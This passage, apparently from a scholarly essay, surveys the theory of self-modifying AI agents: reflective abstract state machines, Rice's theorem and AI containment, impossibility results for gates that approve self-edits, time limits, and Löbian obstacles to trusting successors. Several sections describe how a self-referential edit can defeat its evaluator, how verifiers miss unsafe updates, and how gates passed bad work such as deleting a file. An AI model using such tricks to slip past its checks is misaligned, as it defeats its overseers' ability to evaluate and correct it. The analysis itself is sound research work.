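2. Each state is a mathematical structure: a set of objects together with functions on them. The names of the functions stay the same throughout, and it makes no difference which particular objects play which roles.
3. There is a finite list of terms $T$ such that, whenever two states agree on the value of every term in $T$, the algorithm makes the same changes to both.

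Gurevich calls the third postulate "bounded exploration". For the shop's original policy, $T$ could contain little more than the number of boxes, the threshold of 20 and the order size of 50. If these are the same in two states, the policy does the same thing in both, whatever else is different.

Gurevich proved that for every algorithm that satisfies the postulates, there is an *abstract state machine* that has the same states and matches the algorithm step for step. An abstract state machine has one rule, which combines assignments and if-then-else choices and carries out a fixed number of them at once.

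Self-modification appears to break the second and third postulates. If the agent adds a line about the weather forecast to its policy, it needs a name for the forecast, and its next order depends on a term that wasn't in $T$. Gurevich considered both difficulties. For instance, an algorithm that colours a graph may seem to need a new relation for each new colour. But its finite program must handle colours systematically, so it can use a single relation $C(i,x)$, meaning that point $x$ has colour number $i$. He wrote that when a program changes itself, "the so-called program is just a part of the data", and the "real program", which changes this data, stays the same.

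*Behavioural Theory of Reflective Algorithms I* (Schewe and Ferrarotti, 2020) calls Gurevich's remark "only partially correct". The real program must be able to turn data into executable code and pieces of program back into data, and Gurevich's sequential algorithms don't have these operations. His remark does hold if the real program is an interpreter that works through the stored program a little at a time. But the stored program can grow without limit, and a rule that looks at only a fixed list of terms cannot carry out all of it in a single step, so the interpreter doesn't match the agent step for step.

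### A machine that keeps its rule in its own state

Schewe and Ferrarotti therefore extended the theory to *reflective* sequential algorithms, which can change themselves. Their first postulate is the same as Gurevich's. The second requires every state to include a representation of the algorithm that produces the next state. All initial states must contain the same algorithm, and new function names may appear as it runs. The third provides an infinite reserve of unused names and the operations for converting between program and data. Because the reserved names have no meaning yet, a fixed description can supply them without specifying what they will stand for.

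The corresponding machine has a special location named `self`. It contains a tree with two branches, one for the current list of function names and the other for the current rule. At each step, the machine takes the rule from `self`, applies it to the current state and makes all the resulting changes at once. These changes may alter the rule in `self`, and the machine then follows the new rule at the next step.

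The operation *drop* turns a piece of program into data, such as the text of a rule, and *raise* turns it back into something the machine can carry out. Suppose the agent wants to put the condition "fewer than 30 boxes remain" into its policy. An ordinary assignment to `self` would make the machine check the shelf and store "true" or "false". *Drop* makes it store the condition itself. On the next step, *raise* turns the stored condition into a test that the machine can apply.

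The fourth postulate replaces bounded exploration with a two-stage condition. The first stage evaluates the terms in a fixed finite list $W$. Some of the results may themselves be pieces of program, from which an operation $\beta$ extracts the terms they contain. The second stage evaluates these extracted terms. Two states *strongly coincide* over $W$ if they agree at both stages. The postulate requires the algorithm to make the same changes to any two states that strongly coincide.

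For machines that use `self`, the list $W$ needs only one entry, `self`. Before the agent adds its line about the weather, the first stage gives the original policy, and the second stage looks up the number of boxes. Afterwards, the first stage gives the new policy, so the second stage looks up the forecast as well. $W$ stays the same even though the terms extracted from it change.

*Towards an ASM Thesis for Reflective Sequential Algorithms* (Ferrarotti, Tec and Turull Torres, 2017), an earlier sketch of the theory, gives an example of a rule whose formula grows forever. The rule first sets $f$ to $g$ and rewrites its own formula as $g+a$. At the next step it sets $f$ to $g+a$ and rewrites the formula as $g+a+a$, and so on. No finite list contains all these formulas, but a finite $W$ is enough because it can refer to the formula's place in the program, whatever the formula is.

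In 2017, the claim that one kind of machine could match every self-rewriting algorithm was still a conjecture. Schewe and Ferrarotti later proved it by showing that every machine of this kind satisfies the four postulates, and that every algorithm satisfying the postulates has a machine with equivalent behaviour. The machine may represent its program differently from the original algorithm, as long as the represented programs change the rest of the state in the same way.

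For the second direction, they first show that any single step can be written as a rule that uses only terms from the two-stage evaluation. They then group the states by which terms in $W$ have equal values. Because $W$ is finite, there are only finitely many such groups, so one long if-then rule can cover them all.

The resulting machine's rule has one part that acts on the ordinary data and may change from step to step, and another that rewrites `self` and is the same in every state. So the proof that was meant to correct Gurevich still contains his unchanging program, which can now use *raise* and *drop*. Even an algorithm that changes how it rewrites itself has an equivalent in which the rewriting part is fixed.

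This theorem doesn't replace Lu's, because it doesn't guarantee that a Turing machine could carry out the steps. According to *Exact Exploration* (2024), Gurevich's postulates also cover idealised algorithms that calculate with exact real numbers or draw figures with compass and straightedge. Concluding that a self-modifying agent is computable still requires Lu's premise that each step is computable. This premise is true for ordinary software, but it is less certain if the hardware can change too, as Kampis argues.

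### What a universal interpreter rules out

A model that can describe every self-rewriting program rules out very little about any one of them. With the right files on its first day, the shop agent could order screws in any computable way. If the owner knows only that the agent runs on a universal interpreter, she can't rule out an order for 50,000 boxes next Monday.

She also couldn't discover from the agent's behaviour that the model was wrong. Lu proves that any finite set of yes-or-no answers is consistent with a computable source, since a program could contain a table of those answers. They are also consistent with an uncomputable source. So no finite record of orders could show that the agent does something the interpreter can't reproduce.

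The first-day files and the inputs make the model much more informative because together they determine every later order. The owner may still have to run the whole process to learn what those orders are.

She can learn more in advance if the agent cannot edit some part of itself. Lu's question-asking agent has a guard that it cannot rewrite. Before each question goes to the teacher, the guard checks whether the answer already follows from earlier replies. Suppose the inputs are numbers whose features are their last three binary digits, and the agent has asked about 3 (011) and 5 (101). It doesn't need to ask about 6 (110), because 6 has a 1 exactly where 3 and 5 differ, so the first two replies determine the third. The guard rejects 6 and asks about 1 instead.

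Every question that passes the guard therefore adds something new. With three features, the agent needs at most three questions, after which it answers correctly for every whole number. This holds however badly the agent rewrites its list of questions, because the guard limits how long the list may run and can fall back on useful questions of its own. The guarantee would be lost if the agent could also rewrite the guard.

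The shop's owner could do something similar by building a limit of 200 boxes per order into the interpreter. The agent could still rewrite all three of its files, including the updater, but she would know that no order would ever exceed 200 boxes.

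## The view that a complete description still leaves questions no procedure can answer

Running a copy of the agent can't show the shop's owner that it will never order more than 1,000 boxes, even if she has every future sales figure. Rice's theorem implies that no program can answer this question correctly for every agent by reading its files. People who stress this result accept that a fixed model can generate everything the agent does, but deny that any procedure can answer every question about its behavior.

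### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what results a program returns for each input and on which inputs it runs forever. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Orders 50 boxes on the first Monday" is a semantic property, but "contains the number 50" isn't, because the policy could use 5 × 10 instead and place the same orders.

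Suppose there were a tester that could tell, for any policy, whether it orders 50 boxes on the first Monday. It would solve the halting problem as follows:

1. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$.
2. Write this policy: "Run $M$ on $w$. When it finishes, order 50 boxes."
3. Give the text of the policy to the tester, without running the policy.
4. If $M$ halts on $w$, the policy orders 50 boxes. If it doesn't, the policy never gets past its first instruction. The tester's answer therefore reveals whether $M$ halts on $w$.

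The same proof works for other properties. Replace "order 50 boxes" with the behaviour of any program that has the property. The new program then has the property if $M$ halts, and otherwise runs forever on every input. (If programs that run forever on every input also have the property, use a program that lacks it instead and reverse the tester's answers.)

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this construction to the question of whether a program will harm people. Its example program runs a Turing machine in isolation and then carries out an instruction that harms people. The program does harm if and only if the Turing machine halts, so no procedure can tell for every program whether running it would harm anyone.

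They conclude that containing a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. But they define containment as blocking a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. Blocking every harmful program is easy if some harmless ones can be blocked too. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is also pessimistic about confining powerful AI, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

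### An edit that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Self-improving agents raise a narrower question, which is whether a proposed edit makes the agent better. Moser and colleagues study this with a gate $V$, a program that takes the current agent $p$ and a candidate $q$, always halts, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. In practice the gate might be a set of tests or an automated reviewer. Their simplest score is

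$$J(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if program } p \text{ halts on input } 0 \text{ and outputs } 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The candidate is an improvement if $J(q)>J(p)$. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is both sound and complete, and they checked the proof in Lean.

In the shop, let input 0 stand for the first Monday and output 1 for placing an order. Suppose the current agent has a bug and never orders anything, so $J(p)=0$. Someone proposes this policy:

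> Run the gate on the current files and on these edited files. If the gate accepts the edit, order nothing. If it rejects the edit, order 50 boxes.

The policy can refer to "these edited files" because of Kleene's recursion theorem. There are two cases.

If the gate accepts the edit, the shop installs it. On Monday the new policy runs the gate, gets the same acceptance and orders nothing. $J(q)$ is therefore 0, so the gate is not sound, because it accepted an edit that improves nothing.

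If the gate rejects the edit, the shop keeps the old files. If the shop had installed the edit, the new policy would have run the gate, got the rejection and ordered 50 boxes. $J(q)$ is 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement and is not complete. The owner would probably never find out, because the rejected edit never runs.

The gate can't avoid this by trying out the edit first. The edited policy begins by running the gate, which would try out the edit again, and so on. Since the gate must halt, it has to stop the trial at some point, say after a million steps, and reject the edit. The edited policy has no such limit, so it runs the gate to the end, gets the rejection and orders the boxes.

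Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Once the current agent is fixed, "better than the current agent" is a non-trivial semantic property of the candidate. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the gate's verdict to make that verdict wrong, which is a formal model of an agent gaming its evaluator. The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Under such a score, an edit that only makes the agent faster doesn't count as an improvement.

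### Gates that search, toss coins or keep secrets

A gate may not need to classify every edit correctly if it can find one good edit in a list. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher, which reads the code of the program that generates the list of edits. The searcher must return an improvement whenever the list contains one, and must never return anything else.

This is impossible too. Let the generator's first proposal be a program that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if the searcher doesn't. All the other proposals are copies of the current agent, which scores 0. If the searcher picks the first proposal, that program outputs 0 and is no better than the current agent. If the searcher returns a copy or nothing, the first proposal outputs 1, so the searcher has missed an improvement.

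Adding chance doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and is wrong with probability at most one third on any edit. Only finitely many sequences of tosses are possible for a given edit, so an ordinary program could go through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. That program would be sound and complete, which the first theorem rules out.

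An edit that defeats the gate exists even if the gate's code is secret. Secrecy makes that edit harder for a proposer to write, but the proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts or comments. If the gate has a memory that changes over time, there is a defeating edit for each possible state of that memory.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a computable procedure in this model. However, the human may still be wrong.

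### Time limits and what they miss

Both guarantees hold again if the gate considers only what happens within a time limit. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if program $p$ outputs 1 on input 0 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. If the number of proposals and the time for generating each one are also limited, a searcher can generate the proposals, run each for $T$ steps, and return the first that beats the current agent on $J_T$. The searcher always halts and never returns a non-improvement by this measure. If the generator keeps to its time limit, the searcher also finds an improvement whenever the proposals include one.

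The self-referring edit is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole searcher before producing an output, and the searcher runs for more than $T$ steps. The edit therefore times out and scores 0, so rejecting it is correct. The limits can differ between agents, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

Moser and colleagues extend this to agents that interact with their surroundings over a fixed number of steps. They assume that the possible actions and observations are finite in number, that all probabilities and rewards are exact fractions, and that each action has a time limit. If arbitrary computable real numbers were allowed instead of fractions, it could be impossible to decide whether one score is higher than another.

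The guarantee covers only the bounded score, though, and this can rise while the true score falls. Suppose there are six tasks, and the true score counts those the agent eventually completes, while the bounded score counts only those it completes before a timeout. Each edit makes one slow task fast but breaks another slow task:

| Agent | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Bounded score | True score |
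|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After edit 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After edit 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After edit 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every edit, and the agent can eventually do only half as much as before. This can happen without self-reference or an adversary. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-evaluating the agent with a longer timeout, which would reveal the loss here. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

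### Will a safe agent stay safe?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether any procedure can verify that an AI is safe, and whether it will stay safe after its next self-modification. For a fixed AI with unlimited possible inputs, the obstacle is Rice's theorem. One can check a single finite system exhaustively, though this may take impossibly long. However, no procedure can decide for every safety statement whether it holds on all finite systems.

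Suppose an AI changes, and let $\Phi$ be the editor that turns each program into the next. Under certain conditions on $\Phi$, whether a program keeps its safety status after the edit is also a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no procedure decides it for all programs.

For example, suppose a policy takes the number of a week and returns the number of boxes to order. Call it safe if it always returns an answer and never orders more than 100 boxes. The editor replaces each order size $n$ with the difference between $n$ and 110, so 50 becomes 60 and 5 becomes 105. Now take any program $M$ and consider this policy:

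> In week $y$, run $M$ for $y$ steps. If it has halted by then, order 5 boxes. Otherwise order 50.

This policy is safe whatever $M$ is. After the edit, it orders 105 boxes in some weeks if $M$ halts, and 60 every week if $M$ doesn't. So even though we know the policy is safe now for every $M$, no procedure can determine for every $M$ whether it will be safe after one edit.

Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. This doesn't follow. If the same editor starts with the policy "order 50 boxes every week", the policy alternates between 50 and 60 forever, but simple arithmetic proves that it will never exceed 100. The theorem rules out a general procedure for all starting policies, but it doesn't rule out a proof about this one.

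The paper makes a similar argument about supervision. A second AI that can fully audit the first must be just as expressive, so whether it will stay reliable is also undecidable, and the same problem applies to a third AI auditing the second. This rules out a general method for verifying supervisors, but a particular supervisor could still be simple enough to verify.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a test of an AI's behaviour on finitely many inputs can approve an AI that misbehaves on all the others. This is a weakness of testing, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code, because the text "order 50 boxes every week" specifies what happens in every week.

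*DoppelVet* (2026) studied this blind spot in agents that update their own programs and memories. Some updates gave the agent's verifier identical evidence but had different effects on safety. The paper's remedy is to construct an alternative that the verifier can't distinguish from the proposed update, and to run both from the same state before the agent adopts anything. Over ten rounds of self-updating, this cut the share of runs with degraded safety from 30.39% to 0.43%. Knowing that an update can evade a verifier is therefore not enough to determine how often such updates get through, or how much a better check would help.

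### Undecidable in general, known in particular

To show how hard containment would be, Alfonseca and colleagues pointed to about 40 Turing machines with five working states and two symbols that looked as if they would run forever from a blank tape, though nobody had proved it. Nine years later, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, gave a computer-checked proof that decides whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. No single program decides halting for machines of every size, but that general limit left no five-state machine undecided.

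A problem can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases. A single yes-or-no question about one agent on given inputs is decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer. We may not be able to find out which answer is correct, and it may not be provable in a given formal system. These limitations are different from undecidability, and Rice's theorem doesn't establish them for any particular agent.

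In a 2011 editorial in Communications of the ACM, Moshe Vardi argued that undecidability may matter less in practice than people had feared. He cited Terminator, a tool for proving that programs halt. It can't succeed on every program, but it worked on many real ones and found subtle errors in Microsoft's software. Vardi argued that most real programs that halt do so for simple reasons, because programmers rarely think of deep ones.

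This is less reassuring for an agent that writes its own code, especially if it benefits from code that its gate can't analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues also doubt that methods for restricted classes of programs could help with a superintelligence, which would use a universal programming language and take the state of the world as input. However, a gate can reject the programs it can't analyse, even if they are written in a universal language.

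### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, treats undecidability as a mark of agency and argues that some questions about the future of any truly autonomous system are undecidable. Azadi calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its current input, its actions come partly from its own internal logic, and it can read from and write to its environment. The proof uses these abilities to build an agent that simulates a universal Turing machine, with the environment as its tape. Whether this agent ever reaches a halting state is then undecidable.

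But this shows only that some autonomous agents are universal. A vending machine that counts its stock and reorders by its own rule could meet all three conditions. If the machine and its surroundings have finitely many states and follow fixed rules, every such question about its future is decidable. Azadi adds the premise that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, but that premise isn't part of the definition of autonomy, and it comes close to assuming that the agent is universal.

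Azadi also connects undecidability with *computational irreducibility*, a term associated with the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if no method finds its result significantly faster than running it. An irreducible process can still be decidable. A program that calculates for exactly a trillion steps and then prints a digit may have no shortcut, but we can decide what it prints by running it.

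Azadi's formal definition doesn't capture irreducibility either. It requires the shortest program that produces the result from the input to be about as long as the process's running time. But the process's own program produces the result, and its length stays the same however long it runs. Processes whose running time grows without limit therefore can't satisfy the definition, although it was meant to describe them.

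*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly argues that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable and irreducible behaviour. Some questions about a universal system are undecidable, but we can't infer from this how predictable the system is on the tasks people give it, since a universal computer might only ever run a calculator program.

### Agents built to halt

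*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and recommends building systems with guarantees from the start. For example, a standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always halts. If each input has $L$ bits, one can in principle check the network's output on all $2^L$ inputs, though even 100-bit inputs give more than $10^{30}$ cases.

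They suggest that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable, but this is true only if the inputs are also limited. The policy that runs $M$ for $y$ steps halts every week, yet no procedure can determine for every $M$ whether the policy will ever order 5 boxes.

An easier method is to filter the outputs with a second program, which replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any system that halts, without checking all its possible inputs. But the system may become less useful, and somebody has to write a filter that captures what people want. A filter that checks outputs one at a time can also miss harm that accumulates. For instance, a limit of 200 boxes per order wouldn't stop the shop agent from ordering 200 boxes every hour.

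Melo and colleagues note that an agent can lose the halting guarantee by running a model in a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces endless loops in agents to feedback paths that no effective limit covers. The simplest remedy is a counter. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves that its loop ends within a set number of rounds, whatever the language model writes, because the counter rises by one each round and the final stop is unconditional. Some developers already use such limits. Among 663 agent configurations from GitHub, *λ_A* (2026) found 86 that capped the number of iterations, along with five other ways of stopping.

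Limiting attempts takes more care when a later step can send an earlier one back for repair. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each step a worker, a gate that the worker can't edit, and a limited number of attempts. A repair restores the attempts of the steps that run again. If each step had its own repair allowance, two steps could keep sending each other back forever. With a single shared limit of $R$ repairs, the total number of attempts is at most $R+1$ times the sum of the steps' individual limits. For three steps with four attempts each and two repairs, the maximum is 36.

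This guarantees that the process stops and that no step counts as finished without the gate's approval, but the gate can still be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their own gates by deliberately damaging finished work, and found 47 gates that could pass bad work, for example because deleting the file satisfied the check. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged versions, but they accepted 23.3% of versions with new kinds of damage.

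Any of these limits may stop an agent that would have succeeded with more time. If the agent can modify itself, the counter must also be kept where the agent can't edit it.

### Restricted edits and supplied proofs

Another option is to restrict what the agent may change. Suppose the shop agent can change only its reorder threshold, from 0 to 99 boxes, and its order size, from 1 to 100. That leaves 10,000 possible policies, and the owner could test them all against a fixed sales record before the first day. But she would give up improvements such as adding the weather forecast.

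*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies a looser restriction to coding agents. The agent can change both the software around its language model and a small component that steers the model, but not the model itself. Each change must pass a statistical gate with a fixed error budget. On 52 software problems, the full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. However, the gate can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces.

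The agent could instead keep a universal language but supply a proof with each edit. The gate then only has to check the proof, not find it, and checking always halts. If the proof system proves only true statements, the gate is sound. One such design is the Gödel machine, an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), a Lean checker that the agent can't alter also makes the final decision, but it checks the agent's solutions to mathematical problems, not whether the agent's edits are improvements.

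A gate that requires proofs will reject some good edits, and Moser and colleagues show that, for the score $J$, it rejects infinitely many. A program could list every edit that such a gate accepts by going through all possible proofs. But no program can list exactly the real improvements, because that would require confirming that the current agent scores 0, and an agent may score 0 because it runs forever. If the gate rejected only finitely many improvements, a program could list them along with the accepted edits, and so list exactly the real improvements, which is impossible.

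## The view that an agent cannot certify its own rewriting within one fixed proof system

An agent that accepts only proved improvements will eventually consider a successor that also works by proof. It must then prove that this successor is an improvement, even though the successor reasons at least as well as it does. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and a related theorem of Martin Löb limit what the agent can prove. The question is therefore whether an agent can use one fixed set of axioms as a model of itself and keep trusting that model as it rewrites itself.

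### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that may rewrite any of its software, but only after proving from its axioms that the rewrite will pay. The hardware follows a fixed rule $F$ that turns each state into the next. The software consists of an ordinary problem solver, which acts on the world, and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever the designer knows about the environment, the goal, and the initial software itself. (Software can contain its own full description, as Kleene's theorem shows.)

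The searcher looks for a program called *switchprog*, which would carry out a rewrite, together with a proof of this "target theorem":

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's state, $Env$ is the state of the environment, and $u$ is the expected future reward. *Switchbit* is a bit that is 1 if the machine runs *switchprog* at time $t_1$ and 0 if it keeps searching. Once the machine has the proof, it sets the bit to 1 and runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher, except a few values that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

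The machine can't write down a false theorem, because only six instructions can change the proof under construction, and every line they add is an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a record of what is in memory at that moment.

The searcher tries many small proof-writing programs. It gives each program $w$ a share of time $P(w)$, with larger shares for shorter programs. In phase $i$, it runs every program with $P(w)\ge 2^{-i}$ for $2^iP(w)$ steps. If program $w$ would find the proof in $f$ steps, the whole search takes at most a fixed multiple of $f/P(w)$ steps. Since $1/P(w)$ can be extremely large, the searcher may be the first thing worth rewriting.

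The target theorem compares the value of switching now with the value of continuing to search, which includes any better rewrite the machine would find later. A machine that switches has therefore proved that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber concludes that every such rewrite is globally optimal, "assuming consistency" of the axioms. The proof doesn't have to calculate either value. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment the change takes, whatever the exact rewards.

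Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and remarks that humans couldn't do much then either. But people adopt unproved improvements all the time. The shop agent did the same when it raised its reorder threshold based on a replay of past sales, which cannot prove anything about future sales.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Then $\neg\Box(0=1)$ states that $T$ is consistent, meaning that it doesn't prove $0=1$. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if $T$ is consistent, it cannot prove this statement.

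Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general:

$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

The statement $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ means "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". $T$ can prove this statement only if it also proves $\varphi$, even though the statement seems harmless to anyone who believes in $T$. Gödel's theorem is the special case where $\varphi$ is $0=1$.

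The proof of Löb's theorem needs three facts about $T$. If $T$ proves a statement, it also proves that it does so. $T$ can prove that provable statements have provable consequences. And $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\Box\Box\varphi$ for every $\varphi$. By the diagonal construction, there is also a sentence $L$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box L\rightarrow\varphi$. In other words, $L$ means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Now suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. Then $T$ also proves each of these lines:

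1. $\Box L\rightarrow\Box(\Box L\rightarrow\varphi)$, because $L$ implies $\Box L\rightarrow\varphi$.
2. $\Box L\rightarrow(\Box\Box L\rightarrow\Box\varphi)$, from line 1.
3. $\Box L\rightarrow\Box\varphi$, because $\Box L$ implies $\Box\Box L$.
4. $\Box L\rightarrow\varphi$, from line 3 and the supposition.
5. $L$, because line 4 is what $L$ means.
6. $\Box L$, because $T$ has just proved $L$.
7. $\varphi$, from lines 4 and 6.

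The box can also mean "known" or "believed". According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same conditions. They also assume that an agent's knowledge is true, or at least that its beliefs are consistent, so they become contradictory once the agent can form sentences like $L$. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid this.

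### Why the agent can't approve a successor like itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew the consequence for self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive it for an agent with a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in $T$ that it is at least as good as the default.

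Suppose the shop agent's default is to order 50 boxes, and the suggestion is to install a faster successor with the same default, the same rule for accepting suggestions and the same theory $T$. Let $G(b)$ mean "action $b$ is at least as good as ordering 50 boxes". The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will take some action $b$, though the agent doesn't know which.
2. According to the successor's code, either $b$ is the default or the successor has found a proof of $G(b)$ in $T$.
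3. If $b$ is the default, $G(b)$ is obviously true.
4. If the successor has found a proof, then $\Box G(b)$.
5. Therefore $G(b)$.
6. Either way, the successor does at least as well as the default, so it is safe to install.

The agent cannot take step 5, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. It would need to prove $\Box G(b)\rightarrow G(b)$ for every action the successor might take, and by Löb's theorem $T$ proves this only if it already proves $G(b)$. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that no possible action, not even ordering a million boxes, is worse than ordering 50. The agent's designer can take step 5 because she believes that whatever $T$ proves is true, but the agent cannot use her argument to justify building a successor.

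The obstacle doesn't prevent every rewrite. If the agent can work out what its successor will do, it can prove directly that those actions are good. It can also ask for the successor's proof and check it. In Weaver (2013), *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems. When the assistant reports a success, the machine still has to check the whole proof line by line, even though it already knows the result. But a more intelligent successor is useful because it will find actions its predecessor couldn't foresee. *Embedded Agency* uses the term "Vingean reflection" for trusting such a successor without being able to predict it.

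One could also change the rule for acting. Weaver considers a machine that accepts a proof that $A$ is provable wherever it would accept a proof of $A$. This solves the problem with the assistant, but a harder case remains. Let $A(n)$ mean "the number $n$ doesn't encode a proof of $0=1$ in $T$". $T$ can prove that every $A(n)$ is provable. If $n$ doesn't encode such a proof, $T$ can prove $A(n)$ by a finite check. If $n$ does, $T$ is inconsistent and proves everything, including $A(n)$. But $T$ can't conclude that $A(n)$ is true for all $n$, since that would prove its own consistency.

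Weaver solves this by adding a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect justification. The extended system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. But it has no general rule for getting from "$A$ is assertible" to $A$, so the designer must accept an agent that acts on assertible statements.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine meets the Löbian obstacle whenever it considers switching to another Gödel machine with the same axioms. They also find that the machine can't prove that switching now is strictly better than continuing to search, because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If the axioms were inconsistent, the search could "prove" that any program is worth adopting, and might by luck pick the best one.

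This second argument has exceptions. Schmidhuber describes an environment where a machine gets the greatest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial software begins with a long, unrewarded set-up phase. No program can get more reward than pressing the lever gives, even one adopted because of a false proof, so the machine can prove that it should start pressing now.

The Löbian obstacle also differs from the limit on gates, though Moser and colleagues describe the two as related. Their theorem used a candidate designed to contradict the gate's verdict, whereas the Löbian obstacle arises even if the successor is a faithful copy of the agent with a faster processor.

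### The procrastination paradox

It is tempting to give the agent the missing principle as an axiom. One can write down a theory $T$ with an axiom for each statement $\varphi$ that says "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", where $T$ includes these new axioms. By Gödel's theorem, the result is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate what could go wrong with an agent whose goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or leave itself unchanged until tomorrow. It reasons:

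> Suppose I don't press the button today. Tomorrow I will either press it or have a proof that it will get pressed later. Whatever I prove is true, so the button gets pressed either way, and I can leave it for today.

The next day, the agent is in the same situation and reasons the same way. Each day's agent leaves the task to the next, and none of them ever presses the button. This mistake is possible only because the chain of delegation has no end. If there were a last day, that day's agent would have to press the button, and the earlier agents would have been right to rely on it.

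An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't justify relying on a proof it will produce tomorrow, so it presses the button today. Here the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from accepting a bad argument for delay. Fallenstein and Soares therefore want a repair that lets an agent delegate to its successors without letting it delegate forever.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the effect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch, for proofs of length at most $k$. Suppose a system proves, for all large $k$, that if $\varphi[k]$ has a proof of length at most $k$, then $\varphi[k]$ is true. Then for all sufficiently large $k$, $\varphi[k]$ has a proof of length at most $k$.

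This can help agents that read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Consider a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within the length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. If it meets a copy of itself, a short enough proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists if the limit is large enough, and both programs find it. They then cooperate as they proved they would, whereas the procrastinating agent does nothing after finding its proof.

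### Weaker theories for later agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest repair is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ with the added principle that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can take step 5 for a successor that uses $T_6$, since $T_7$ includes the principle that whatever $T_6$ proves is true. The successor can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. But after seven rewrites the agent is down to $T_0$ and can't justify another in this way. An agent that starts with $T_{1000}$ reaches the same limit after a thousand rewrites.

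Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only true statements, in which each $T_n$ proves that any statement of a certain form is true if the next theory, $T_{n+1}$, proves it. These are statements that something checkable holds at every time, such as "up to time $\ell$, the AI has not destroyed the world", for all $\ell$. An agent can therefore move from $T_0$ to $T_1$ to $T_2$ and so on indefinitely.

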